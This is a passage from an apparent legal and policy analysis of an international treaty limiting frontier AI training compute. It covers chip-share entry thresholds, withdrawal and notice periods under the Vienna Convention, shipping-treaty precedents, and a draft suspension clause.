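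A state outside the treaty can also gain by hiding chips. Suppose the ratifying states have 80 of the world's 100 units, short of the required 85 percent, and one outsider has the other 20. If the outsider conceals 6 units, the visible total falls to 94, and the ratifying states' share rises to 80/94, or 85.1 percent. The treaty takes effect and its members stop large training runs, while the outsider still has all 20 units. An outsider that wanted to block the treaty would instead reveal all its chips.

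Drafters could reduce both problems by letting each table expire after a year and basing the next one on a date before the recount is announced. Chips installed after the announcement would then not count, although governments would know that some recount was coming. Requiring the United States and China by name to join would help more, because the weights would then only decide how many other countries had to join.

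### When members no longer hold the share

Members can leave a treaty once it is in force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because the number of parties falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless the treaty says otherwise. The International Law Commission reasoned that this number is a condition for entry into force, and that negotiators who wanted it to apply permanently could easily have said so. The remaining parties can still agree to end the treaty, or use whatever right they have to leave.

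Article 55 of the Vienna Convention refers only to the number of parties, so it does not directly cover a treaty whose parties fall below a required share of GDP or computing power. Such a treaty would very likely stay in force too, unless its own terms said otherwise. The International Law Commission's reasoning about the number of parties applies equally to their share, and under Article 42 a treaty can end only through its own provisions or those of the convention. None of the convention's provisions makes a lost share a reason for termination.

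A member might instead invoke Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances. It would have to show that the other members' weight was an essential basis of its consent, that nobody foresaw the change, and that the change radically transformed its remaining obligations. A 90 percent entry condition would help show the first. The second would be difficult to show, because negotiators who allow withdrawal plainly foresee that members may withdraw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks Article 62 is more likely to apply if a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than its members.

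The members' share of computing power can fall below the threshold even if no one leaves. Suppose members start with 90 units of computing power and stop adding to them, while outsiders start with 10 and grow 2.5-fold a year. The members' share falls to 78 percent after one year and 59 percent after two. Export controls are supposed to prevent this, but if they fail, members' compliance could reduce the share of computing power the treaty covers.

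Several shipping treaties state explicitly what happens if their members' combined weight later falls. A 1971 treaty set up a fund to compensate victims of oil spills from tankers, and was to remain in force until fewer than three members were left. After a replacement took effect in 1996, membership fell from 76 states in May 1998 to 45 by the time the fund's assembly discussed how to wind it up, according to IOPC Funds (2020), the organization that runs such funds. The last few members could have been left to pay for any new spill. A 2000 protocol therefore provided that the treaty would end when membership fell below 25 states, or twelve months after the assembly noted that the members' contributing oil had fallen below 100 million tonnes. The treaty ended on 24 May 2002, when membership fell to 24, according to a University of Oregon treaty database.

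The 2010 convention on hazardous cargoes has a more careful rule, with thresholds for termination well below those for entry into force. According to CIL's *2010 HNS Convention*, at least twelve states must join, and importers in those states must have received 40 million tonnes of relevant cargo in the previous year. The convention ends if membership falls below six states. It also ends, twelve months after the annual data are due, if those data show less than 30 million tonnes. Between 25 and 30 million, the members' assembly can keep it in force if it considers the drop exceptional. A small fall in trade soon after entry into force therefore cannot end the convention. IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026) reports that states met the last entry condition in May 2026, with 49.5 million tonnes, so the convention will take effect in November 2027.

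An AI treaty should copy that gap but probably not the automatic ending. If the treaty ended for everyone at 85 percent, any member with enough chips could free all the world's developers by leaving. Yet the United States would hardly agree to remain bound after China had left, or the reverse. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, ended for all its parties once any one of them had given two years' notice, and Japan eventually did. For AI, a milder clause could read:

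> If the United States or China withdraws, any other party may suspend the limits on training from the day the withdrawal takes effect. If the parties hold less than 75 percent of the world's AI computing power in two successive annual counts, they shall meet within 30 days to decide whether the limits continue.

Suspension would leave the inspections and chip declarations in place, so the remaining members could restore the limits without negotiating a new treaty. The second sentence would still depend on an honest count of outsiders' chips.

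### Four months' notice or twelve

A state that wants to leave must keep to the limits until its notice period ends. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice. The International Law Commission preferred a longer notice period to protect the other parties. Scher and colleagues also appear to ask for twelve months.

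Finke's analysis, presented at a workshop in July 2026, assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to limit the computation used in AI training, while some weaker states remain outside. Members would have five years to agree on conditions for relaxing the limit. If they failed, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could leave in the meantime because of extraordinary events.

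The four-month withdrawal period is based on construction times. Finke imagines an outsider that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data center for them. Members should be able to leave the treaty in time to stay ahead. The fastest large data center so far took about four months to build, while the fastest planned site of about a gigawatt is due to take twelve. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether, partly because earlier withdrawals from treaties have caused so much trouble. For example, many states still don't recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

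This reasoning depends on a high limit. Finke assumes that it is about as much computation as one American data center contributes to a current frontier run. Under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, an outsider could exceed it in a month with several hundred or a thousand chips, without first building a large site, so even four months' notice would be too long for members to stay ahead of the outsider.

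The length of the notice period matters less between members than against an outsider. If China gave notice, the United States could do the same the next day, and both would be free of the treaty at almost the same time. A longer period would give diplomats more time to change both governments' minds, but it would slow members' response to an outsider. If an outsider started building a site that took four months to finish, and a member gave twelve months' notice the same day, the outsider could train there for eight months before the member was free to respond. That is longer than the lead of about seven months that Finke attributes to the United States over China.

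A treaty could require twelve months' notice for an ordinary withdrawal and four months' when an outsider is preparing a training run above the ceiling. Members would have to agree on the evidence that such a run was coming, and a government that wanted to leave quickly would have reason to exaggerate it. Members might do better to raise the ceiling for everyone in the treaty, which is how Finke expects limits to be relaxed in normal times. They could then respond to the outsider and still keep their inspectors in one another's data centers.
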